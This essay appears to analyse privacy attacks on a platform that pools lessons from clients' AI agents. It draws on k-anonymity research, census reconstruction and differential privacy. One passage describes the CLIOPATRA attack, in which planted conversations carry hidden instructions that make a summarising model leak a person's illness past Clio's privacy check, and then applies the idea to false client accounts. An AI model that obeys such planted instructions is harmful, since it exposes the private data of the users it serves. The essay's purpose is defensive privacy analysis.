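Requiring a lesson to draw on a minimum number of clients protects each client by hiding it among the others. *k*-anonymity applies the same idea to tables of records about people, requiring each record to match at least *k* − 1 others. Computer scientists have spent two decades attacking this idea, and most of their attacks also work on lessons.

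Suppose 12 of a platform's 40 clients are manufacturers, including the chip packager, and the platform shares a lesson once five clients' work supports it. Suppose the platform then shares this lesson: "When a manufacturer fails a customer's quality audit, send corrected test records before asking for a new inspection." The lesson doesn't single out any of the 12, but each client whose work supports it has failed an audit and would rather its other customers didn't know.

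### When the whole crowd shares the secret

*ℓ-Diversity*, by Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues, gives the example of a woman who wants to know why her neighbour Bob is in hospital. The hospital has published a 4-anonymous table of its patients. Bob's age, nationality and postcode match four records, and all four patients have cancer. She can't tell which record is Bob's, but she still learns that he has cancer. Researchers call this a homogeneity attack.

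In a table, groups whose members all share the same condition arise by chance. Machanavajjhala and colleagues estimate that if 60,000 records fall into groups of five and there are three possible conditions, about one group in 81 will share a single condition, which exposes roughly 740 people. A lesson's five supporters always share the experience it describes, because only clients that had that experience count as supporters. Anyone who learns that the packager is one of the five therefore learns that it failed an audit.

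Even without knowing who the supporters are, a recipient can infer that at least five of the 12 manufacturers have failed an audit. If the recipient had given each client an independent 10% chance of having failed one, the probability for each manufacturer rises to about 43%. If the lesson had been about companies in general, five supporters among 40 clients would have raised it only to 15%. A higher minimum doesn't solve the problem. With a minimum of eight, the lesson would appear much less often, but when it did appear, the recipient could infer that at least two thirds of the manufacturers had failed an audit.

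Some of this rise is not a leak under the with-and-without test. If the work of nine other manufacturers supported the lesson, the recipient would suspect the packager almost as much even if the packager had never joined the platform. The packager's contribution matters most when the lesson has exactly five supporters.

Background knowledge lets a recipient rule out some of the candidates. In another example from Machanavajjhala and colleagues, a patient called Umeko matches four records, two with heart disease and two with a viral infection. Umeko is Japanese, and heart disease is rare among Japanese people, so the attacker concludes that she almost certainly has the infection. In the audit example, a company that buys from several of the manufacturers may know that four of them have passed every audit. That leaves at least five failures among eight candidates, so the average chance that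 a candidate failed is at least 62.5%. A recipient who can rule out seven manufacturers knows that the remaining five all failed.

### ℓ-diversity and t-closeness

Machanavajjhala and colleagues proposed ℓ-diversity to repair both weaknesses. Every group of matching records must contain at least ℓ "well-represented" values of the sensitive attribute, such as ℓ different illnesses. To be certain about one patient, an attacker must then rule out at least ℓ − 1 illnesses. One strict version measures how evenly the values are spread. It requires the sum of −*p* × log(*p*) over all the values to be at least log(ℓ), where *p* is the share of the group with a given value. For a group of two patients with cancer, one with heart disease and one with an infection, the sum is about log(2.8), slightly less than the log(3) it would be if the three illnesses were equally common.

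A platform could adapt this by requiring that the clients supporting a lesson learned it in different circumstances. The advice to send corrected test records might come from one client that failed an audit, another that changed laboratories and a third that found its own mistake. If the text mentions none of these circumstances, someone who knows that the packager supported the lesson can no longer infer from this that the packager failed an audit.

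But different circumstances can be equally embarrassing. *t-Closeness* (Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian, 2007) gives the example of a group whose members have a gastric ulcer, gastritis and stomach cancer. The illnesses differ, but an attacker still learns that each member has a stomach problem. Similarly, failing an audit and finding a mistake in test records both suggest trouble with quality.

ℓ-diversity also ignores how common a value is outside the group. In another of their examples, 1% of 10,000 people have tested positive for a virus. A group that is half positive and half negative is as diverse as two values allow, yet it raises each member's apparent risk from 1% to 50%. A group with 49 positives and one negative gets the same diversity score as one with 49 negatives and one positive.

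Li and colleagues therefore proposed *t*-closeness, which requires the distribution of sensitive values in each group to be within a distance *t* of the distribution in the whole table. They reason that anyone who publishes a table means to reveal the overall distribution, so the rule should limit only what a reader learns about particular people beyond that. They admit that the rule hides links between people's attributes and their sensitive values, which researchers may want to study. The practical meaning of a given *t* is also unclear, because a rise from 1% to 11% and a rise from 40% to 50% count as the same distance.

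Applying *t*-closeness to supporters would rule out the audit lesson, because all of its supporters have failed an audit, compared with about 10% of clients. A strict *t* would allow only lessons whose supporters have much the same secrets as other clients. It might allow a tip about a spreadsheet bug, but it would block most lessons about handling a difficult situation, because those come from clients who have been in one.

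Neither repair protects against everything a recipient might know. Machanavajjhala and colleagues accept that no publisher can release useful information and also guard against arbitrary background knowledge. Dwork and Naor proved a similar result for statistical databases.

### Comparing March with April

Suppose a lesson needs at least five supporting clients to enter the store. It is missing in March and appears in April, and one new client, a carmaker, joined in between. An observer might conclude that the carmaker was the fifth supporter. Comparing two releases to isolate one contributor is called differencing, and statistical offices guard against it when they publish overlapping tables.

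The conclusion is certain only if nothing else could have brought the count to five. The observer must know the minimum and know that no existing client's work added support during the month. The platform must also have used the same model and the same rules for matching lessons in both months. If it had started grouping similar lessons more loosely in April, the count could have risen without any new evidence.

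The assumption about existing clients is the most likely to fail, because they also kept working during April. Suppose four clients already supported the lesson, each of the other 36 had a 1% chance of adding its support during the month, and the carmaker had a 20% chance. The chance that at least one of the 36 did so is about 30%. When the lesson appears, the probability that the carmaker supported it therefore rises from 20% to about 45%, which is a strong hint but not proof. If the April update had processed only the carmaker's files, that probability would be 100%.

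A platform can weaken the hint by updating the store every quarter, after several clients have joined and existing ones have done more work. A store that updates every night, like SkillClaw's, gives an observer many more chances to connect a new lesson with a new client.

### Combining separate releases

Two releases that each satisfy *k*-anonymity can together expose someone. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) describes an employer who knows that Alice, aged 28, visited two hospitals. One hospital's table has four records that could be hers, and the other's has six. AIDS is the only condition that appears in both groups, so the employer concludes that Alice has it.

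Ganta and colleagues tested this attack on two sets of US census records, one with about 30,000 people and the other with about 70,000. From each set, they drew two samples that shared 5,000 people and anonymised the samples separately. They then tried to work out the shared people's occupations, assuming that an attacker could find each person's group in both samples. With *k* = 5, the attack left only one possible occupation for about 12% of these people in the smaller set and 60% in the larger one. It left four or fewer for more than 60% in the smaller set and about 95% in the larger one. One likely reason for the difference is that the larger set had 247 possible occupations and the smaller one only 14, so two groups from the larger set were less likely to share an occupation by coincidence.

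ℓ-diversity and *t*-closeness reduced the exposure, but considerable breaches remained. They also made the data much coarser. With *k* = 10, the average group in the larger set grew from 45 records to about 450 in one test of ℓ-diversity and 1,300 in one of *t*-closeness.

The packager could face a similar attack if it used two platforms. Suppose a rival knows that the packager is about to enter a new market and that its work on the move has supported a lesson in each platform's store. One store's recent lessons for chip packagers cover customers in cars, medicine and defence, and the other's cover cars, phones and satellites. Each lesson may have five supporters, but only the car market appears in both stores, so the rival can infer that the packager is entering it. A platform can check new lessons against its own earlier ones, but not against those in a store it doesn't control.

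The same problem has occurred in a real dataset. Harvard and MIT made the records of 476,532 students on the online course platform EdX 5-anonymous, to comply with US student privacy law, and then published them. Their experts protected 17 overlapping sets of attributes separately. Sixteen sets each covered one course and included the student's gender, year of birth, country, enrolment and number of forum posts. The seventeenth covered the full list of courses a student had taken.

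Cohen (2022), in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, combined the sets and found that 7.1% of the students had a unique record. Many students had left out personal details, which made some apparent matches ambiguous, but 1.9% (9,125 students) were still unique after allowing for this. The list of courses alone was unique for 245 students. Cohen suspects that the experts first made the lists 5-anonymous and later deleted some students' records to protect the other sets, which left some lists with too few matches. A platform could make the same mistake if it counted a lesson's supporters and then removed a client's work without recounting.

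Cohen then paid $119.95 for a month's access to a LinkedIn search service and looked for 135 of the students by their course certificates. He identified three, with an estimated confidence of 90% to 95%, and could see that each had failed to complete at least one course. He wasn't allowed to contact them to confirm the matches. Three in 135 is a low success rate, especially since he had chosen students who were easy to single out, but his subscription showed him only some profiles. The result matters because defenders of *k*-anonymity had dismissed earlier attacks by arguing that experts hadn't anonymised the data properly.

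### How careful editing can reveal a supporter

Cohen's other attack, downcoding, requires no outside information about the people in a table. It recovers detail that the publisher removed, and it works because publishers try to remove as little as possible. Suppose a publisher blanks out whether two people are old so that their records match. If both were old or both were young, the records would already have matched on this point and the publisher could have left it in. An attacker can therefore infer that exactly one of them is old.

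Cohen proved that, for some kinds of data, this attack works against every method that generalises along a fixed hierarchy and never more than necessary. It recovers some of the removed detail in a constant fraction of the records for one realistic kind of data, and can recover everything with high probability for a more contrived kind. The attack works even if the publisher treats every attribute as something an outsider might know, and it defeats ℓ-diversity and *t*-closeness. Cohen didn't test it on anonymisation software, and he knew of no free package guaranteed to remove no more detail than necessary.

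A platform that wants useful lessons has a reason to keep as much detail as it can. Suppose its clients include exactly four manufacturers, three chip packagers and a carmaker. It publishes a lesson only if at least three clients support it, and it always uses the narrowest wording that covers three supporters. If a lesson begins "When a manufacturer…", the three packagers cannot all have supported it, because the platform would then have written "When a chip packager…". So at most two packagers did, and the carmaker must be the third supporter. Anyone who knows the rule and the client list can work this out from a single lesson. The platform could sometimes use broader wording than it needs to, but those lessons would be less useful.

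### Recipients, impostors and partners

A recipient may itself be one of the five supporters. It can then recognise its own contribution to the text, so any detail it doesn't recognise came from one of the other four. If two supporters share what they know, only three others remain. Insiders may also know a lot about one another. In the EdX data, classmates could see one another's forum posts, and 120 students had a unique combination of post counts across the courses. Any of the 20 students who had enrolled in all 16 courses could have identified those 120.

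One party can also pose as several clients. *CLIOPATRA* describes such an attack on a local copy of Clio, the system that summarises groups of similar conversations. The attacker knows a particular person's age, sex and one symptom, and wants to learn their illness. If the minimum group size is 50, the attacker plants 49 conversations that mention these details and contain hidden instructions for the summarising model to include the illness. If the person's real conversation falls into the same group, the group reaches 50 and Clio publishes the summary.

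The researchers targeted 100 invented patients whose conversations they mixed with 1,000 real ones. Using Claude models in their copy of Clio, they found the right illness for 39% of the patients, compared with 22% when guessing from the details the attacker already knew. When the attack answered only if a suitable summary appeared, it gave an answer for 17% of the patients and was right every time. In a separate test with four families of models, Clio's final privacy check caught none of the 163 summaries that revealed an illness.

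Having more conversations reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it. With 100,000 conversations, the cautious version of the attack gave an answer for only 2% of patients, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms. Those answers were still all correct. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that outside testers had been unable to identify any users through Clio. *CLIOPATRA* objects that the audit didn't consider outside researchers, or people they know, planting conversations to expose a user.

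On a platform with a minimum of five clients, an attacker would need only four false ones. Their agents could work through invented audit failures at chip packagers, and a lesson about such failures would then appear only if a real client's work also supported it. If only one real client were a chip packager, the attacker would learn whether it had dealt with such a failure. Secret methods are safer if the platform requires each supporting client's work to support every detail of a lesson, because the false clients can't support an order of heating steps that they don't know. But they could test a guess by running jobs that use one particular order and seeing whether a lesson about it appears. Wang and colleagues say that a real shared memory would need defences against people who deliberately contribute misleading lessons, but they didn't evaluate any for MIXUA.

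Four false business accounts are harder to set up than 49 conversations, because a platform can check company registrations and payment details. It could also count only clients with a long history of ordinary work toward the minimum. These checks don't help when genuine clients are connected to each other. Suppose the packager has licensed its heating order to four partners under confidentiality agreements. All five are real, separate companies, and their work supports every detail of the lesson, so the platform would publish the packager's trade secret.

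Clients in the same industry also tend to have the same problems at the same time. If five packagers each have a 30% chance of failing an audit for unrelated reasons, the chance that all five fail is about 0.2%. If they all bought the same faulty testing machine, that chance could be close to 30%. Estimates like the figure of one group in 81 assume that people's secrets are unrelated, so they can badly understate the risk within an industry.

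### Details that only one client supports

A model that merges several clients' lessons may include information that came from only one client. *From Single to Multi* (2024) gives an example of a model that is asked to summarise only what several documents have in common but includes information they don't share. The paper tests for this problem using sets of up to ten news articles or conversations.

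An agent could also add a client's detail to a shared lesson long after the lesson has met its minimum. In ShareMem, from Hu and colleagues, a change to one user's memory can lead to an edit of the shared pool. If a platform with a minimum count worked this way, the audit lesson might already have 20 supporters when the packager's agent added "especially for heat damage from the second oven". Readers would assume that this detail reflected many clients' experience, although it came from one. The rule that every supporter must back every condition would have to cover later additions too.

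### When a simple threshold is enough

Defenders of minimum counts can accept all of this and still argue for using one. A count is easy to apply, and clients can understand a promise that at least five of them support every lesson. Li and colleagues likewise call *k*-anonymity simple and easy to understand. An attacker who knows only the attributes that *k*-anonymity has made identical across records can't pick out a person's record with confidence greater than 1/*k*. A minimum count also stops the most obvious exposures, such as a lesson about a takeover that came from the platform's only chip packager.

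This defence is strongest for secret methods. Suppose that every detail needs five independent supporters and that only the packager knows its heating order. None of these attacks would then get the order into the store unless the attacker guessed it first. The defence is weaker for facts about a client's situation, because a lesson about failed audits reveals something about its supporters however many there are.

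For those facts, the defence depends mostly on how many clients could plausibly be supporters. When there were five supporters among 40 plausible clients, suspicion of each client rose from 10% to 15%, but with five among 12 it rose to 43%. A platform with thousands of clients could publish fairly specific lessons and still have many plausible supporters for each one. It could also set a higher minimum, which helped in the census experiment. With larger *k*, fewer people were exposed, and giving the attacker four releases instead of two made little difference.

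A platform with 40 clients could still use a minimum count for broad lessons about things nobody minds admitting, such as a bug in public software. If clients in other circumstances have also learned the audit lesson, the platform would do better to drop its condition and advise companies to send corrected test records before any new inspection.

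## Can useful lessons survive the noise when clients are few?

The amount of noise that differential privacy requires doesn't depend on how many people contribute. With ε = 1, the voting rule described earlier releases a lesson reliably only when about 17 or more clients support it. A platform with 12 clients therefore can't release any lesson reliably, while one with 10,000 often has enough clients that have had the same problem.

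The 2020 US census is the largest trial of this kind of noise. It covered 331 million people and produced figures for blocks with fewer than ten residents, so it shows how the same method affects large and small groups.

### Why exact counts can give away individual answers

The US Census Bureau must by law keep people's answers confidential. In the 1990, 2000 and 2010 censuses, it relied mainly on publishing totals and on swapping, in which it exchanged the locations of some households with those of similar households elsewhere. It treated totals as much safer than individual records. When it released records from the 2010 census, it included only a tenth of them and gave no location smaller than an area of 100,000 people, but its tables gave counts for single blocks, some with only one resident.

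In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that anyone can rebuild a database from enough accurate totals. Suppose a platform publishes how many clients in various groups have failed an audit. If it reports one failure among clients A and B, and two among B and C, then B and C have failed and A hasn't. The two counts reveal all three results, even though the platform never published any individual client's result. If each count could be off by one in either direction, six of the eight possible combinations of results would still fit.

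Small errors stop protecting secrets as the number of published counts grows. Dinur and Nissim showed that if *n* people each have one yes-or-no secret and every count is wrong by much less than √*n*, an attacker can recover nearly all the secrets from a manageable number of counts about random groups. With 10,000 people, √*n* is 100, so errors of a few people per count would offer little protection. A publisher has to add more noise or publish fewer counts. With 12 clients, there are only 4,096 possible combinations of secrets, and each exact count rules out many of them.

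### The Bureau's attack on its own tables

*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Census Bureau tested this on its own tables. The Bureau had published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, and the researchers used about 5 billion of them, covering sex, age, race and ethnicity.

Records for small blocks could be worked out from the tables without special software. One table showed that a block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident, who was white. A second showed a white man aged 25 to 29, and a third showed that he wasn't Hispanic. For larger blocks, a program searched for a set of records that agreed with every table.

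In 70% of inhabited blocks, which held 97 million people, only one set of records fit the tables. Ages were grouped, mostly into ranges of five years or less, but everything else was exact. An attacker could confirm that the solution was unique without seeing any confidential data. An earlier attempt that left out two of the tables had uniquely determined the records of 83 million people, so adding those tables exposed another 14 million.

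The rebuilt records were copies of the swapped ones, but 91.9% of them still matched the original answers when the researchers compared age groups, and 46.6% matched when they compared exact ages.

The rebuilt records have no names, so the researchers matched them by block, sex and age to each of two files of named people, and took each person's race and ethnicity from the matching rebuilt record. One file came from commercial data sold around 2010. The other used the names and ages in the census itself, to represent an attacker with excellent information. The percentages in the first two columns are shares of the people in each file.

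| Source of names | Matched to a rebuilt record | Confirmed as correct | Share of matches that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial data | 57.9% | 23.9% | 41.2% |
| Census responses | 97.0% | 75.5% | 77.9% |

### How much of it was luck?

The Census Bureau reported that 46.48% of its reconstructed records matched a real person on every attribute, including exact age. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) argued in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* that an attacker could do almost as well by guessing. They filled simulated blocks with people of random age and sex, then drew more random age and sex combinations and found a match in the block 52.6% of the time. Giving everyone the most common race and ethnicity in their block would be right in 77.8% of cases, so guessing should match about 40.9% of people on every attribute.

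They also noticed that the Bureau's match rate was three times as high in large blocks as in small ones. Rebuilding should work best in small blocks, while chance matches are more likely in large ones.

The Bureau's later figures support part of this objection. When Abowd and colleagues ignored the rebuilt race and ethnicity and guessed the most common ones in each block, the number of confirmed matches with the commercial file rose from 68 million to 76 million. The 68 million total is therefore a poor measure of how many people the tables exposed. Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, argues that such guessing isn't an attack, because census data is supposed to show which group is the majority in a block.

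Abowd and colleagues respond with the with-and-without test. If nearly everyone in a block is white, a stranger can guess that a particular resident is white whether or not she answered the census. That guess fails for people who differ from their neighbours. The researchers therefore looked at blocks with only one possible solution, and at residents there who were the only person of their sex and age group and whose race or ethnicity wasn't the most common in the block.

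For these people, the rebuilt records were correct about 95% of the time. Guessing the most common race and ethnicity was correct about 3% of the time, and guessing at random in proportion to the block's population about 21%. With the better file of names, the attack proposed a match for 2.42 million of these 3.36 million people and was correct for 2.30 million. If one of them had stayed out of the census, the attacker would have found no record of that person in the tables.

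Muralidhar (2022) raised a different objection in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables and each assigns different identities. This is fair for exact ages, which the block tables mostly don't give. But it fails for the 97 million people in blocks where only one reconstruction fits, and Abowd and colleagues calculate that nationwide, at most 20.1% of the reconstructed records could differ in race or ethnicity from the records used to make the tables.

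The Bureau's reply is convincing about who was exposed, but it doesn't show that anyone was harmed. *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census confidentiality, reports no documented case of an outsider using data from the ten-yearly census to reveal an identified person's answers. Ruggles and Van Riper add that a person's age, sex and race are often easy to find elsewhere. Abowd and colleagues respond that a larger attack, which they didn't attempt, might reveal a same-sex marriage or an adopted child. On a platform, the packager is like the resident who differs from the neighbours, and its takeover plans are secret and valuable to a competitor.

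### What noise did to the 2020 census

For 2020 the Bureau replaced swapping with a differentially private system, which Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2022) describe in *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm*. The system adds noise to counts at each geographic level, from the nation through states and counties down to blocks. It then adjusts the results from the top level down so that no count is negative and the smaller areas add up to the larger ones. It creates one artificial record per person to fit the adjusted counts, and the Bureau makes its tables from those records.

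The Bureau kept a few totals exact, including each state's population, which determines its seats in Congress, and the number of housing units in each block. The privacy guarantee doesn't cover these totals. The Bureau could publish the program and its settings, whereas swapping worked only if the Bureau kept the details secret.

The Bureau set the total ε for the data used to draw voting districts at 19.61 (17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing), with a δ of one in ten billion. Leaving δ aside, an ε of 19.61 allows a result to be about 330 million times as likely with one version of a record as with another, which is almost worthless as a worst-case guarantee.

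The system did much better against an actual attack. Abowd and colleagues ran the 2010 answers through the 2020 system, with the settings for the main population tables, and repeated their reconstruction. For the unusual residents described above, the attack's success rate fell from 95% to about 22%, roughly the same as random guessing in proportion to the block's population. One reason is that the Bureau divided its budget among a huge number of counts, so each count had far more noise than the total ε suggests. But the attack was designed for exact tables, and one designed for noisy tables might do better. *Census TopDown* (2022), a study of the effects on redistricting, calls the system's overall privacy guarantees poorly understood.

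The protection made figures for small places much less accurate. The table below gives the share of rebuilt records that matched a real resident of the same block on sex, age group, race and ethnicity.

| Residents in the block | 2010 method | 2020 method |
|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 74.0% | 8.0% |
| 10–49 | 93.0% | 18.2% |
| 50–99 | 93.1% | 27.3% |
| 250–499 | 91.4% | 52.6% |
| 1,000 or more | 91.7% | 76.0% |

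A low match rate protects residents but makes the figures less useful to anyone studying a single block. Many of the errors cancel out when someone adds blocks together, so noise has little effect on figures for a large county.

Adjusting the counts after adding noise causes errors that don't cancel out. Suppose four blocks have no Asian residents and a fifth has 100. Noise might turn the four zeros into −2, 2, −1 and 1. Raising the negative counts to zero leaves three residents who don't exist. If the five blocks must still total 100, the system has to remove three people from the fifth. Repeated across the country, this moves people on paper from places where a group is large to places where it is small or absent.

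In 2021, Christopher Kenny, Shiro Kuriwaki and colleagues looked for such effects in test versions of the 2010 data that the Bureau had run through the new system. They found that it systematically undercounted racially or politically mixed precincts, and concluded that districts drawn from the noisy data would probably break the rule that districts must have equal populations. Abowd and colleagues cite two other studies, one by Bureau staff, that found the data suitable for drawing districts. A platform could avoid the errors that come from adjustment, since it only has to decide which lessons to release and doesn't have to publish counts that add up.

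### The ban on noise

In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce, which oversees the Census Bureau, banned adding noise to any statistical product of that bureau or the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Under its order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), both must instead prefer coarsening, which means publishing less detail, for example by rounding or grouping ages. They may withhold figures only as a last resort.

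In August, the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explained that the ban also covers swapping and synthetic data. The Bureau plans to release trial data in mid-2027 to help it choose a method for the 2030 census. Figures it has already published, including those from 2020, won't change. The Census Project's *STANDARD DEVIATIONS* (2026) describes such orders as internal directives that don't require public comment. Since the order isn't a law, a later secretary of commerce could presumably withdraw it.

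The order gives priority to accuracy, but the Bureau's own experiments suggest that the older methods aren't safe. Johnson and Bowen write in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that the order moves the Bureau closer to its standards for the 1980 census, which the Bureau has since called insufficient. When Abowd and colleagues considered the 1980 rules for withholding figures as an option for 2020, they found that the rules would have blanked out up to 83.8% of the cells in the main redistricting tables and removed up to 87.7% of those tables at block level. They also tested swapping half of all households. The attack was still right about three times in four for the most exposed residents, and most statistics were far less accurate than with the 2020 system.

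So the Bureau will probably have to publish less about small places, whichever permitted method it chooses. Hart (2026) reports in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* that the Bureau's leaders have said they aren't discontinuing any products, but he considers the tradeoff unavoidable. For lessons, the two permitted methods correspond to abstraction and a minimum count.

### Twelve, 100 and 10,000 clients

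With ε = 1, the noise in the voting rule shifts a count by one client on average. That is about 8% of a count of 12, 1% of a count of 100 and 0.01% of a count of 10,000. An 8% error would be tolerable by itself, but the threshold of about 14 clients is a larger obstacle for a small platform.

The table below shows the chance that the rule releases a lesson for each share of clients that support it, with the number of supporters in brackets.

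| Share of clients supporting the lesson | 12 clients | 100 clients | 10,000 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | No supporters | No supporters | 0.8% (10) |
| 1% | No supporters | 0.0001% (1) | Nearly 100% (100) |
| 25% | 0.0007% (3) | Nearly 100% (25) | Nearly 100% (2,500) |
| 100% | 6% (12) | Nearly 100% (100) | Nearly 100% (10,000) |

With 12 clients, the rule would almost always withhold a lesson even if all of them had learned it. With 100, it can release a lesson that a quarter of them support, but not one that only a few support. With 10,000, support from fewer than one client in 500 is enough.

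The rule also limits how many lessons can pass at once, since each client may support only one. A hundred clients can give 17 supporters each to at most five lessons, and 10,000 clients to at most 588. Letting each client support more lessons would raise the threshold.

Rare lessons are the first to be lost, even on a large platform. Suppose a fault in an accounting program has corrupted the records of 5 clients out of 10,000. A warning could save others from the same loss, but with only five clients supporting it, its chance of release is about 0.006%. A more common lesson, such as a reminder to check the date format in a spreadsheet, would pass easily.

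The loss matters more for lessons than for most statistics. A national average is still worth publishing when the figures for small places are inaccurate. But in the ShareMem experiments, sharing helped agents most when few users had the relevant experience, so the lessons most likely to survive the noise are often the ones recipients need least.

### Ways to make the noise matter less

A platform with few clients can use broader categories, as the Bureau now must. If a lesson needs support from 17 clients and only 12 of the platform's 40 are manufacturers, a lesson about manufacturers has too few possible supporters. Replacing "manufacturer" with "company" would allow all 40 clients to support it. This works for advice about contracts or spreadsheets, but not for advice about how heat warps a chip, because no retailer has had that problem and the advice means little without its subject.

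A larger ε lowers the threshold but quickly weakens the guarantee. If a rival starts out thinking there is a 2% chance that the packager is planning a takeover, the last column below shows how high that estimate could rise, ignoring δ.

| ε | Threshold | Supporters for a 97% chance of release | Highest possible belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.1 | 17 | 13% |
| 2 | 7.6 | 9 | 53% |
| 4 | 4.3 | 5 | 98% |

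With ε = 4, the platform could share lessons that five of its 12 manufacturers support, but the guarantee would no longer rule out a rival becoming almost certain about the takeover. With the census's ε of 19.61, the threshold would be 1.7, so the rule would in effect require at least two clients. The census could use such a large total because it divided that total among many counts. A platform that used all of it on one vote would add hardly any noise.

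Releasing lessons less often lowers the threshold considerably. Suppose the platform limits total ε to 1 and total δ to one in a million over a year. With a single annual release, the threshold is 14 clients. With monthly releases, each release gets a twelfth of both budgets, and under the simplest accounting the threshold rises to 188. But with one release a year, a warning about a fault found in January might not reach other clients until December.

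The platform could protect single trajectories instead of clients. If each of 12 clients contributes 30 trajectories, there would be 360 votes instead of 12, and many lessons would reach the threshold of 14. But a busy client could then reach the threshold alone, so this option gives up the protection that a client with a confidential project most needs.

A platform that writes its lessons in advance can use a lower threshold. The threshold has to be as high as 14 only because the rule leaves out lessons with no supporters. If the platform instead adds noise to the count for every lesson on its list, even those with no supporters, it can set any threshold and needs no δ. With ε = 1 and a threshold of six, a lesson with nine supporters has a 97.5% chance of release.

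About one in every 800 lessons on the list would pass with no evidence behind it. This does little harm if the platform has written only sensible advice from public knowledge. But agents couldn't share anything new. Also, if each of the 12 clients has one vote, only one lesson in each release could have nine supporters.
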